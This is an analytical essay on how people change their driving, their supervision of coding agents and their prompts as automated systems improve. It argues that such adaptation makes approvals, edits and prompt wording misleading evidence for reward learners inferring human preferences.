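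The same insurance data give a better test. Features that warn or brake only in an emergency reduce claims, and claims fall further in cars with more of these features. If drivers offset every gain in safety by taking more risks, claims would not fall. A defender of risk homeostasis could reply that drivers don't compensate for emergency braking because they seldom notice it. That is a fair reply, but it limits the theory to safety gains that drivers notice.

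How drivers adapt also depends on the system. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 53% of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Owners choose their cars, so not all of this difference comes from the technology or its marketing.

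Some driver-assistance systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, while others let the driver and the car share the steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to the first kind were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. Their reluctance makes sense if touching the wheel usually turns off the assistance. An observer who did not know how the car responds might conclude that they disliked steering.

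Newer monitors use a camera to follow the driver's gaze, so drivers can't get around them as easily by resting a knee on the wheel. Two studies in Munich in 2024 tested such a monitor with 45 people, who each made five drives through a simulated city. The car warned them if they looked away for more than 5 seconds at a stretch, or for a total of 10 seconds in any 30. They spent about 20% of the time looking away, and this share stayed about the same from the first drive to the last. Among people whose car handled everything perfectly, single glances away seemed to get longer over the first four drives, though the researchers did not test that trend statistically. A monitor that limits the total time spent looking away may still allow drivers to change how long each glance lasts.

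On the last drive, the car failed without warning to react to a barrier across its lane. Two of the 22 people whose car had worked perfectly until then hit the barrier, as did one of the 23 whose car had regularly reached its limits and issued requests to take over. There were too few collisions to compare the groups, but the second group reacted significantly sooner. This fits the trust explanation, because the earlier requests had given them reasons to keep watching.

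### What a model of manual driving would get wrong

A developer who fits a human model to records of manual driving, then uses it to infer what people value when the car assists them, will misread many of the signals. In manual driving, a small turn of the wheel usually means that the driver has noticed the car drifting. In an assisted car with a torque sensor, the driver may only be dismissing a reminder. The gap to the car ahead shows how a manual driver balances time against safety, but with assistance the driver chooses it from a few settings. One of the Australian drivers normally stays 10 km/h below the limit but sets the cruise control exactly at the limit. Under the model, this driver would appear to become less cautious when using cruise control.

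Comparing assisted with manual driving also mixes the effects of the assistance with the effects of driving conditions. People choose when to switch the assistance on, and they tend to do so in light traffic and good weather. They might have done some of the same things on the same stretch of road without it.

The most serious mistake concerns distraction. Write the value of picking up a phone, compared with watching the road, as

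$$b - wq$$

where $b$ is what the driver gets out of it, $q$ is how dangerous the driver believes a moment's inattention to be, and $w$ is how much the driver cares about safety. Group B's figures can stand in for the choice, although those drivers were mostly eating and grooming. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, being distracted 7.4% of the time implies a value of $\ln(0.074/0.926)$, or about −2.5. At 24.7% the value is about −1.1. If $b$ is 1, then $wq$ has fallen from 3.5 to 2.1, a drop of 40%.

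A learner that keeps $q$ fixed at its level for manual driving must conclude that these people now care 40% less about safety. But the data fit equally well if $w$ stayed the same and the drivers came to believe that inattention is 40% less dangerous when Pilot Assist is on. That belief may be badly wrong and could kill them, but it is a belief about the car, and the remedy is to correct it. A system that read it as a preference might instead start driving with smaller safety margins because it inferred that its owner no longer minded. The data would also fit a rise in $b$, since a phone is more attractive to someone with nothing else to do.

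Manual driving provides a partial check on whether drivers came to care less about safety. If group B's drivers had stopped caring about safety in general, they should have become more distracted without Pilot Assist too, but their figure did not change significantly (12.8% to 9.6%). This favours the explanation in terms of belief, but only weakly, because the comparison rests on just nine minutes of distraction. In groups A and C, distraction during manual driving rose significantly. Those drivers may have come to care less, grown comfortable in a borrowed car, or carried over habits they had formed with the assistance on.

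Habits formed with assistance can carry over to manual driving. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite an experiment in which people who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after they returned to manual control. One of their own participants, driving a son's older car, forgot that it had no parking sensors and braked millimetres from a pole. Switching the assistance off therefore does not restore the behaviour the developer originally measured, so manual driving recorded after a month of assistance is not a clean baseline for that person's values.

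## How people change what they delegate to AI assistants and what they check

People who use an AI assistant decide what to delegate to it and how closely to check its work. Like drivers using lane centring, they revise both decisions as they see how well it performs. Most of the field data come from coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. The software records when someone approves a step, stops the agent or edits the code it wrote. Developers can use these records to train a reward model, the usual kind of reward learner for language models, to predict which outputs people will approve. But an approval depends on whether the person checked the output, as well as on whether they liked what they saw.

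### Learning where an assistant fails

A user starts with a guess about how often the assistant gets things wrong and refines it by checking. If $p$ is the user's estimate of the chance of an error, $L$ the time lost by missing one and $c$ the time a check takes, then checking is worthwhile when $pL > c$. If a check takes five minutes and a missed error wastes an hour, checking is worthwhile only while the user puts the chance of an error above one in twelve. A user who starts out as if they had already seen one failure in five attempts, and then sees eight successes in a row, lowers their estimate to one in thirteen and stops checking.

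Once the user stops checking, they find out only about obvious failures, such as a program that crashes. Subtle errors go unnoticed, so they don't raise the user's estimate of how often the assistant is wrong. An approval in the first week is evidence about the output because the user examined it, but a later approval may be evidence only of what the user believes about outputs of that kind.

Users also learn which kinds of task an assistant gets wrong, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). People worked with an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. At round 75 of 150, the researchers replaced it with one that was right 85% of the time. Teams did better with the more accurate adviser if it made no new kinds of error, and worse if it did.

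For example, suppose the old version gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, and the user has learned to check exactly those 20, so no errors get through. The new version gets only 15 wrong, but in the worst case all 15 are among the 80 that the user no longer checks. The user then wastes time checking 20 correct answers and approves 15 wrong ones. A reward model trained on those approvals would learn to score the 15 wrong answers as good.

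Bansal and colleagues proposed training each update with an extra penalty for mistakes the old version didn't make, which reduces its accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted that penalty to individual users and got a better trade-off between accuracy and new mistakes on average, though the gains varied widely. The "users" in one of its tests were groups in a data set, such as husbands and wives, so that test doesn't show how real people react to an update.

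People do adjust eventually. In Bansal's experiment, performance settled again after the disruption. In *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates* (2022), Flathmann and McNeese report that the 60 participants in their experiment actively adapted to AI teammates, even when those teammates changed. They argue that designers should make use of this ability. But approvals people give while they are still adjusting can mislead a reward learner, because they reflect expectations about a version of the AI that no longer exists.

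### What usage records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code by default asked permission before each action, but users could let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did it in more than 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work.)

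Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, a new user who doesn't interrupt has already approved every step, whereas an experienced user who doesn't interrupt may be satisfied with what they see or may not be watching.

Interruptions are ambiguous too. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. A reward model that treated every interruption as disapproval would penalise the agent even when it had given enough help.

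People's edits to an AI assistant's work are also hard to interpret. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share them. When the agent wrote virtually all the code that people kept, 65% of its output survived, compared with 56% when the person wrote some of it too. Baumann and colleagues note that the difference could reflect better output or less scrutiny. Code from the sessions where the agent wrote virtually everything also introduced about three times as many security flaws per line, so the higher survival rate is not good evidence of higher quality. But people corrected the agent or complained about its work after roughly 46% of prompts in both kinds of session, so those who let it write virtually everything were not simply passive.

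Experience doesn't always lead people to delegate more. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* of March 2026 compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to use it for work, went back and forth with it more, and were much less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction. How much people delegate also depends on the product. According to Anthropic's June 2026 edition, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the company's chat and office products, but a single prompt in Claude Code. People gave Claude Code more autonomy even when the products used the same class of model.

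People also change which tasks they delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. This shift would change the average approval rate across all sessions even if people judged each kind of work as before.

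### Changed users or different users

Comparing new users with experienced ones doesn't show that experience changed anyone. Anthropic's figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the company published them five months later. To reach 750 sessions by then, someone must have averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that heavily may have been readier to trust it from the start. New users also start with a default setting under which they approve each step, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be people finding the setting they wanted.

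The March report has the same difficulty. Conversations with longer-term users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, by Claude's assessment. The gap was about 3 points when comparing people on the same tasks, and 4 with further controls. Anthropic thinks learning is a plausible explanation, but acknowledges that early adopters may differ from later ones and that dissatisfied users will have left.

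People can differ greatly in both their productivity and how much autonomy they give AI agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. The early adopters of AI had been far more productive than their colleagues before they adopted it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work for only 2%. An approval may therefore be better evidence about the person who gave it than about what they approved.

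A small number of prolific people can also distort the averages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed code changes, at 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed the AI-written ones less often than the rest, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests it came from who submitted the code.

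The best evidence of change within individuals comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 repeat reviewers of AI agents' pull requests through 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. The proposed changes didn't get smaller. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so people weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

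Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust, because comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. This is weak evidence, because reviewers often comment to explain what they want changed, so more approvals would mean fewer comments even if everyone read just as carefully. The agents also received updates during the study, which may have improved their code. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and they accept that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

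Surveys suggest that people can become more or less reliant on AI assistants over time, and more or less careful about checking their work. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 61% of developers said they relied on AI tools more than when they first adopted them, and 15% said less. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed some of the same developers twice and found that they had come to spend more of their time on verification. One participant recalled being much more cautious six months earlier, while another was spending more time asking whether the code was correct, secure and maintainable.

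Workload can change how often people approve work even when their trust stays the same. At one company studied by He and colleagues, each reviewer's load roughly doubled as AI increased the number of pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The share of merged changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. A reward model's training data would contain many more approvals without objections, although reviewers may have run out of time to object.

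### When people approve nearly everything

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of requests for permission to act. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To test whether people were reading the requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

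The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Each of them also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points. Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline fits what the company calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

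Fatigue makes a refusal weaker evidence that a command is dangerous. Suppose people refuse 3% of harmless commands throughout a session. By a rough calculation, they are nearly six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one early in the session, but less than twice as likely after 50 requests. An approval is weak evidence of safety at either point, because people approve nearly everything.

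People examine some other requests more closely. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so their decisions about plans are probably a better source of information about what they want. People who check one thing carefully don't necessarily check another. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

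Some oversight produces no approvals or refusals for a system to learn from. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which developers described setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. Someone who has restricted an agent to a test folder can approve everything it does there without being careless.

The company can also suddenly change which actions people are asked to approve. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Most actions now go ahead without a request for approval, and people tend to decide only when the check has blocked something. A learner that compared approvals from July and September would therefore be comparing routine decisions with unusual ones.

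### From 60% to 90% approval

Suppose someone approves 60% of an assistant's outputs without edits in the first month and 90% in the sixth. The assistant has not changed: given the same task and the same prompt, it does as well as before. In month one, the user checked everything and edited the 40 outputs in every 100 that had a flaw they minded. Any of these changes would be enough to produce the new rate:

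| What changed | How approval reaches 90% | Outputs approved per 100 with a flaw the user would want fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The user checks only a quarter of outputs, and so finds 10 of the 40 flaws | 30 |
| Prompting skill | Clearer requests leave only 10 outputs that need editing | 0 |
| Task mix | Hard tasks, with 45% approval, fall from 70% of the work to 10%; easy tasks stay at 95% | 0 |
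| Standards | The user no longer minds 30 of the 40 flaws | 0 |

A reward model fitted only to the approval rate will attribute the whole change to the outputs or to the user's taste. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, the inferred value of leaving an output alone rather than editing it rises from $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.4, to $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2, so the user appears to like the assistant's work more than five times as much.

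In month six the user approves 30 of the 40 flawed outputs, and the model also learns from these approvals that flaws matter little to the user. That conclusion is wrong if the user approved the outputs out of trust, because the user would still be annoyed to find the flaws. The approval records would look identical if the user's standards had fallen, in which case the conclusion would be correct.

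Lower standards don't necessarily mean that a user's values have changed. The user may accept untidy code because they have stopped caring about it, which would be value change. Or they may care as much as ever but have twice as much code to review and no time to tidy it, which is adaptation if the assistant created the extra work.

A user who learns to write better prompts really does become more satisfied, but the model may attribute the improvement to the assistant's style instead of the prompts. If only the mix of tasks changes, approval within each kind of task stays the same, so a model that takes the task into account can avoid this kind of error. But it will get little new evidence about hard tasks if the user has learned to do those alone.

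A developer could separate some of these explanations by asking the user to carefully re-examine a random sample of the month-six approvals. The user should find a flaw they want fixed in about a third of them if trust was the cause, and in almost none if it was any of the other three. The developer could also record whether the user opened the changes before approving them, so that the model could give less weight to approvals of unread work.

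## How people change their speech and prompts for machines

An assistant's approval rate could rise because users made clearer requests, even if their values stayed the same. People adjust their wording to whoever or whatever they are addressing, so a system that learns preferences from language has the same problem as one that learns from steering. Slow speech, a blunt request or a long prompt may show what a person thinks the machine can handle but little about what they want. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers paid people to get an image generator to copy a given picture.

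### Speaking to be recognised

When a speech recogniser mishears people, they usually repeat themselves more carefully. Sharon Oviatt and colleagues studied this in 1998 with a simulated recogniser that made planned errors, which let them compare the same words before and after a failure. People mainly changed their timing, pausing more often and for longer. They also pronounced sounds more distinctly, and when the recogniser got only part of a sentence wrong, they used pitch and loudness to emphasise that part. Researchers call this hyperarticulation, or over-articulation.

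Over-articulation makes sense with a human listener, but it could make a recogniser of that period perform worse. Developers had trained those programs on ordinary speech, which contains few long pauses between words. Each error led people to speak in a way that was less like the training data, which made another error more likely. A recogniser trained on recordings of people talking to voice assistants should perform better, because those recordings include people carefully repeating themselves.

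Michelle Cohn and Georgia Zellou (2021) compared how 53 people spoke to Amazon's Alexa and to a person in scripted exchanges. Participants spoke more slowly to Alexa than to the person, at a higher pitch and with more variation in pitch. When either partner appeared to mishear a word, participants spoke louder and more slowly, in much the same way for both. People seem to adjust their speech both because they expect a machine to have trouble understanding them and because it makes errors. Better recognition removes the errors at once, but the expectation may last longer, so people may still speak differently to a very accurate recogniser than to each other.

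These changes can also mislead a system that uses tone of voice to estimate how satisfied people are. When people talk to each other, loud, slow speech with exaggerated pitch can be a sign of irritation, but someone repeating an address to a voice assistant may speak that way just to be clear.

### Copying a partner's words

In linguistics, alignment is the tendency of people in conversation to copy each other's words and sentence structures. (This is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.) If one person calls a piece of furniture a "settee", the other becomes more likely to call it that too, even if they would normally say "sofa".

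What people believe about a partner affects how much they copy the partner's words. Holly Branigan and colleagues (2011) had people take turns naming pictures with a partner whose replies all came from a script. Participants copied more when they believed the partner was a computer, and more still when the researchers presented the computer as basic rather than advanced. Because the replies were scripted, these beliefs must have caused the difference.

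When users copy an assistant's words, their replies can be misleading evidence of their preferences. If a travel assistant offers "budget hotels" and the user replies "a budget hotel near the station", the user may care about the price or may only be using a term they know the assistant will recognise. A learning system that doesn't account for this copying will count the assistant's own word as evidence of the user's taste.

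Language models are much better partners than the computers people imagined in 2011, and people's responses to them are less consistent. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, had 20 people play a word game with each other and with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Both players type a word at the same time, see each other's choice, and try again with new words until they pick the same one. In one game the human typed "sunshine" and the model typed "cellar", followed by "stairs" and "rays", "step" and "basement", and "dark" and "ladder". Three rounds later they both typed "door". The screen described the partner as either a human or an AI, and half the time the description was false.

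Games took an average of 8.4 rounds with the model and 6.4 with a person. People also chose words less closely related to their partner's previous word when playing with the model. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that the model chose words closer to the human's than a person would, so people learned to stay near their own words and let the model adapt. The label on the screen made no significant difference, which suggests people were reacting to how the partner played rather than to what they thought it was.

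That conclusion about the label is tentative. With 20 players, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of belief, and the statistical tests compared individual games although each person played several. GPT-4o's different vocabulary may also explain the slower games. But the finding is compatible with Branigan's, because her scripted partners gave people little information besides the label, whereas players in the word game saw new evidence about their partner every round.

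Other recent studies found little sign of people adapting their language to the machine's. In *Mind the Style* (2026), participants did not change the length or phrasing of their messages to suit a chatbot's style. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) used a game in which one partner describes something for the other to identify. Pairs of people normally settle on short, stable descriptions after a few rounds. Pairs of models also formed conventions, but pairs of one person and one model did not.

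*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) tracked the emotional tone of stories that people wrote with a model. The model's tone moved in the same direction as the person's on 58.9% of turns, and the person's moved in the same direction as the model's on 49.2%. If tone could only rise or fall, the two would match about 50% of the time by chance, so the 49.2% figure is weak evidence that people followed the model.

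### How people write to chatbots

People write more bluntly to chatbots than to each other. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality than messages to AI assistants, 5.3% higher for grammar, and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. According to the paper, a model trained only on polished conversations between people may struggle with the messages users send it, much as speech recognisers struggled with over-articulation. Some of the gap may come from differences in who was writing and what they needed.

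The simulated users that developers use to test assistants can be more polite than real users. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that real users were polite in fewer than 5% of cases and neutral in about 95%, while language models playing users were always polite. A reward learner tuned on the simulated users could mistake ordinary neutral messages for signs of displeasure.

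Requests to ChatGPT also changed as people became familiar with it. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users chose to share publicly.

| Feature of the prompt | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Names the action wanted (tasks only) | 62.9% | 48.0% |
| The same, for the first prompt of a conversation | 67.6% | 55.4% |
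| Contains a politeness marker | 16.2% | 10.9% |
| Is a fragment or pasted text (indirect requests only) | 23.8% | 40.0% |

A user who wanted a translation in 2023 might have written "translate this to English", while one in 2025 might write only "to English". Šekrst and Karlić think users have learned how much the system can infer. That is plausible, but ChatGPT also gained many users over those two years, and Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a change in how people write prompts from a change in who is writing them. People may also have become more willing to share untidy conversations.

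Records of individual users over time suggest that most people settle on a way of writing prompts very quickly. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) examined the opening prompts of about 140,000 sessions by 7,955 people on a free chatbot site between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated the task in each prompt from the phrasing around it, so "please write me a poem" and "please fix this code" count as different tasks with similar phrasing.

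People kept trying new kinds of task, about two for every three sessions, but the number of phrasings they used levelled off within about five sessions. According to the curves that Zhu and colleagues fitted to their long-term users, someone with twenty sessions has tried about 14 kinds of task but only three or four kinds of phrasing. People did not converge on the same phrasings, so they were not all slowly discovering one expert style.

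If phrasing settles so early, the change between 2023 and 2025 may come more from new users or new models than from individuals steadily learning. Early settling would also help a reward learner, because after a short initial period, a model of how one person phrases things could stay accurate for months. But a settled habit may not be a good guide to what the person wants, since it may only be the first wording that worked.

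Zhu and colleagues argue that early sessions shape later ones. People who used "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. These people may simply have been more polite to begin with, which the researchers tried to rule out with a regression that gives each person their own baseline tendency to use a word. But early use is also fixed for each person, so the regression can't distinguish a habit created by saying "please" early from one that already existed. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes.

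People seem to change how they phrase prompts when they try a new model. In the logs, 246 people who had regularly used GPT-3.5 tried GPT-4 when the site added it. Their first prompts to GPT-4 differed from their last prompts to GPT-3.5 by much more than those last prompts differed from one another. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration. The comparison shows that phrasing changed at the switch, but not that it became more varied afterwards. The phrasing may also have changed because people used the stronger model for different kinds of work.

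Phrasing also depends on the task. Requests for emotional support differed most from a person's other prompts, by nearly twice as much as a random selection of their sessions did. If someone spent a month asking a chatbot for comfort instead of code, for example, a learning system that pooled all their prompts could mistake the change in task for a change in their personality or their attitude to the machine.

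### Chatbot words in ordinary speech

If people start using a chatbot's words with each other, even conversations with no machine present will show its influence. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) studied transcripts of academic talks on YouTube and found that "delve" and some other words that ChatGPT uses unusually often became more common after its release.

The timing fits, but a word can get into a talk in several ways. Some speakers may have read from a script that ChatGPT wrote or edited, so their own vocabulary may not have changed. Others may have picked up the word from papers and colleagues without using a chatbot. Words also go in and out of fashion by themselves, and researchers who look for words that became more common after a certain date will find some by chance. Unscripted conversation is better evidence than lectures, and following the same speakers over time, with a record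 of who uses chatbots, would be better still.

What people write and say now may be a poor baseline for a reward learner, just as manual driving recorded after a month of assistance may be. A developer who treats recent text and speech as a sample of how people express themselves without AI could also be measuring patterns that came from earlier models.

### An experiment with an assigned goal

Researchers can't tell from chat logs what the user wanted. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by assigning the goal, as in the cursor game. In December 2023 they showed each participant one of 15 pictures and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible with an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was in the top fifth.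 The generator kept no memory of earlier prompts, and participants knew this.

The final analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. The researchers assigned each person at random, and without telling them, to one of three conditions:

- DALL-E 2, an older image model from OpenAI;
- DALL-E 3, its successor, with a hidden instruction to use the prompt as written;
- DALL-E 3 with its default setting, under which the language model GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt first.

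Jahani and colleagues generated ten images from each prompt they scored, because the same prompt gives a different image each time. They used CLIP, a neural network that represents an image's content as a list of numbers, to measure how similar each image was to the target, and averaged the ten scores. A second measure, designed to match human judgments of similarity more closely, gave consistent results.

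People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer on average, and the difference grew over the ten attempts. The proportion of nouns and adjectives was almost the same in both groups, so the extra words were mostly description, not padding. DALL-E 3 users were also more likely to build on their previous prompt than to start afresh.

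The longer prompts were an adaptation to the model and cannot reflect new wants. Everyone was trying to match a picture they were given, for the same bonus, and each person was randomly assigned a model. The model may have made people more hopeful of winning the bonus and so more willing to work for it, but it did not change what counted as a good result.

This change was also the opposite of the one in ChatGPT prompts, where people spelled out less as models improved. The two findings are compatible. A capable model can follow detailed instructions that an older one would have ignored, so people benefit from writing more when they need an exact result. It can also fill in what they leave out, so they can write less when the context makes the request obvious. A learner therefore cannot assume that better models generally make prompts longer or shorter.

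### Replaying the prompts

The two groups differed in both their model and their prompts, so comparing their scores does not show how much each contributed. Jahani and colleagues separated the two by replaying the prompts. They submitted what DALL-E 2 users had written to DALL-E 3, and what DALL-E 3 users had written to DALL-E 2. They also ran every prompt again on its original model, in case the models had changed since the experiment. The table gives the average scores relative to DALL-E 2 users on their own model:

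| Who wrote the prompts | Images from DALL-E 2 | Images from DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

Along the top row, only the model changes, and the score rises by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. This is the model effect. Down the right-hand column, only the prompts change, which adds an estimated 0.0079, or 48%. This is the prompting effect. The researchers estimated the two effects separately, so they don't add up exactly to the total. Someone who upgraded but kept writing prompts for the old model would have missed about half the improvement.

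The split depends on which change comes first. Changing the prompts first, while keeping DALL-E 2, adds only 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and changing the model then adds the other 88%. So about 51% of the gain came from the model alone, perhaps 12% from the prompts alone, and the remaining 37% only from having both. Detailed prompts helped little until a model could follow them. For someone deciding whether to rewrite their prompts after an upgrade, the original order, in which the model changes first, is the relevant one, and there the new prompts account for about half of the gain.

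In a 2025 version of the paper, Jahani and colleagues report that GPT-4 still altered 59% of the prompts that came with the hidden instruction not to rewrite them, though less heavily than under the default setting. The replayed DALL-E 2 prompts went through the same process, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But GPT-4 may have altered short prompts differently from long ones, and any such difference would be counted as part of the prompting effect.

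Replay could help developers separate a change in the user from a change in the machine, because it varies one while holding the other fixed. The researchers could tell which prompts were better because they had the target picture to compare the images with, but an ordinary user's target is what a reward learner has to infer. Without the target, replay can show that a new prompt produces a different image, but not whether the person wrote it to get the same thing more reliably or because they now want something else.

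### When software rewrites the request

When GPT-4 rewrote their prompts by default, people scored only 0.0069 higher than DALL-E 2 users. The rewriting removed 58% of the gain from the newer model (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, which might help with a vague request for an attractive picture but made results worse when people were trying to match a particular image.

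Hidden rewriting also makes it hard to tell which parts of an image the user asked for. If the system saves the rewritten prompt, a reward learner may treat GPT-4's additions as the user's preferences. If it saves only the original, the learner will associate the user's words with an image that partly came from GPT-4's words. The user has the same difficulty when writing the next prompt, because they are responding to an image they only partly asked for.

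One participant, whose target was a photograph of a woman shopping during the pandemic, wrote "BLACK COLORED GLOVES" and "RED PLASTIC BASKET" in capitals. The assigned picture gave this person no reason to care more about the gloves than about anything else in it. Capitals may be the written equivalent of over-articulation, used to stress what the machine has got wrong or seems likely to get wrong. If so, a system that treats emphasis as a sign of strong preference would learn more about the model's weaknesses than about the user.

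### Misreading a longer prompt

Jahani and colleagues describe prompting with a simple formula, in which the quality of the result is

$$Q = 1 - e^{-\theta s x}$$

Here $\theta$ is the capability of the model, $s$ is the person's skill and $x$ is the effort they put into the prompt. Each unit of effort costs $k$, measured in units of quality, so a low $k$ means that the person cares a lot about quality compared with effort. The best amount of effort is then

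$$x^* = \frac{1}{\theta s}\ln\left(\frac{\theta s}{k}\right)$$

The 2025 version of the paper states that effort rises as the model improves, while the published version says only that effort may change. Both versions assume that effort is only a small burden, and in that case the formula implies that effort falls as the model improves. With $s = 1$ and $k = 0.01$, raising $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the best effort from 7.8 to 5.5. However, people with the better model wrote 24% more.

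A learner that uses the formula as its observation model can misjudge how much a person cares about quality. If the number of words is a rough measure of effort, effort rises by 24%, from 7.8 to 9.7. A learner that overlooks the upgrade will explain the extra effort by lowering $k$ to 0.0039, and infer that the person now cares 2.6 times as much about quality. A learner that allows for the upgrade will lower $k$ to 0.00034, and infer that the person cares 29 times as much. The second learner makes the larger mistake, even though it knows about the upgrade, because the formula is wrong about how people respond to a better machine.

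The formula fails because it assumes that a more capable model makes effort less useful, whereas extra detail was more worth writing with DALL-E 3. Jahani and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, and their replay results do not depend on it. But a reward learner would depend on a formula of this kind. The stationarity assumption can still mislead the learner even if it is told which version of the machine a person was using.

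### Logos and later models

In the summer of 2025, the same team ran a second experiment in which 1,857 people used the same image models to design a logo from a short written brief. The brief for a family brewery in Vermont, for example, asked for a pine tree, hops and barley. DALL-E 3 users again wrote prompts about 25% longer. This time the model effect made up 93% of the gain, and the 7% from prompting was not significantly different from zero. Automatically rewriting the prompts did no significant harm.

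The quality scores are less certain here because there was no target to compare the logos with. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to judge which of two logos better fitted the brief. They also tried human judges, who disagreed with one another too much to provide a reliable standard.

People's goals could also change during the logo task. Someone who sees that a model can draw detailed barley may decide they want it. The extra words could therefore express new ideas about the logo as well as a better understanding of the tool. Prompts grew by almost the same amount in both experiments, although only one had a fixed target, so a learning system cannot distinguish the two kinds of change by prompt length alone.

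Much stronger image models have since replaced DALL-E 2 (2022) and DALL-E 3 (2023). The 48% figure comes from one upgrade and one task, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for others. A test on newer text models suggests that rewriting prompts matters less. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) took a prompt that engineers had tuned for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and ran it on Nova 2 Lite, a later model from Amazon. Neither automatic nor manual changes clearly improved the prompt. This shows that a prompt can carry over to a new model, but the test had no users learning a new system over repeated attempts, so it doesn't show that people will leave their prompts alone. In the logo experiment, people rewrote their prompts even though it hardly helped, and a reward learner has to interpret those changes too.

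## How people act when they know a system is learning from them

The people who wrote longer prompts for DALL-E 3 only wanted a better picture straight away, because the generator kept no memory of their prompts. Many recommenders and assistants do learn from their users, so people also have a reason to influence what the system does later. For example, someone may skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want twenty more like it.

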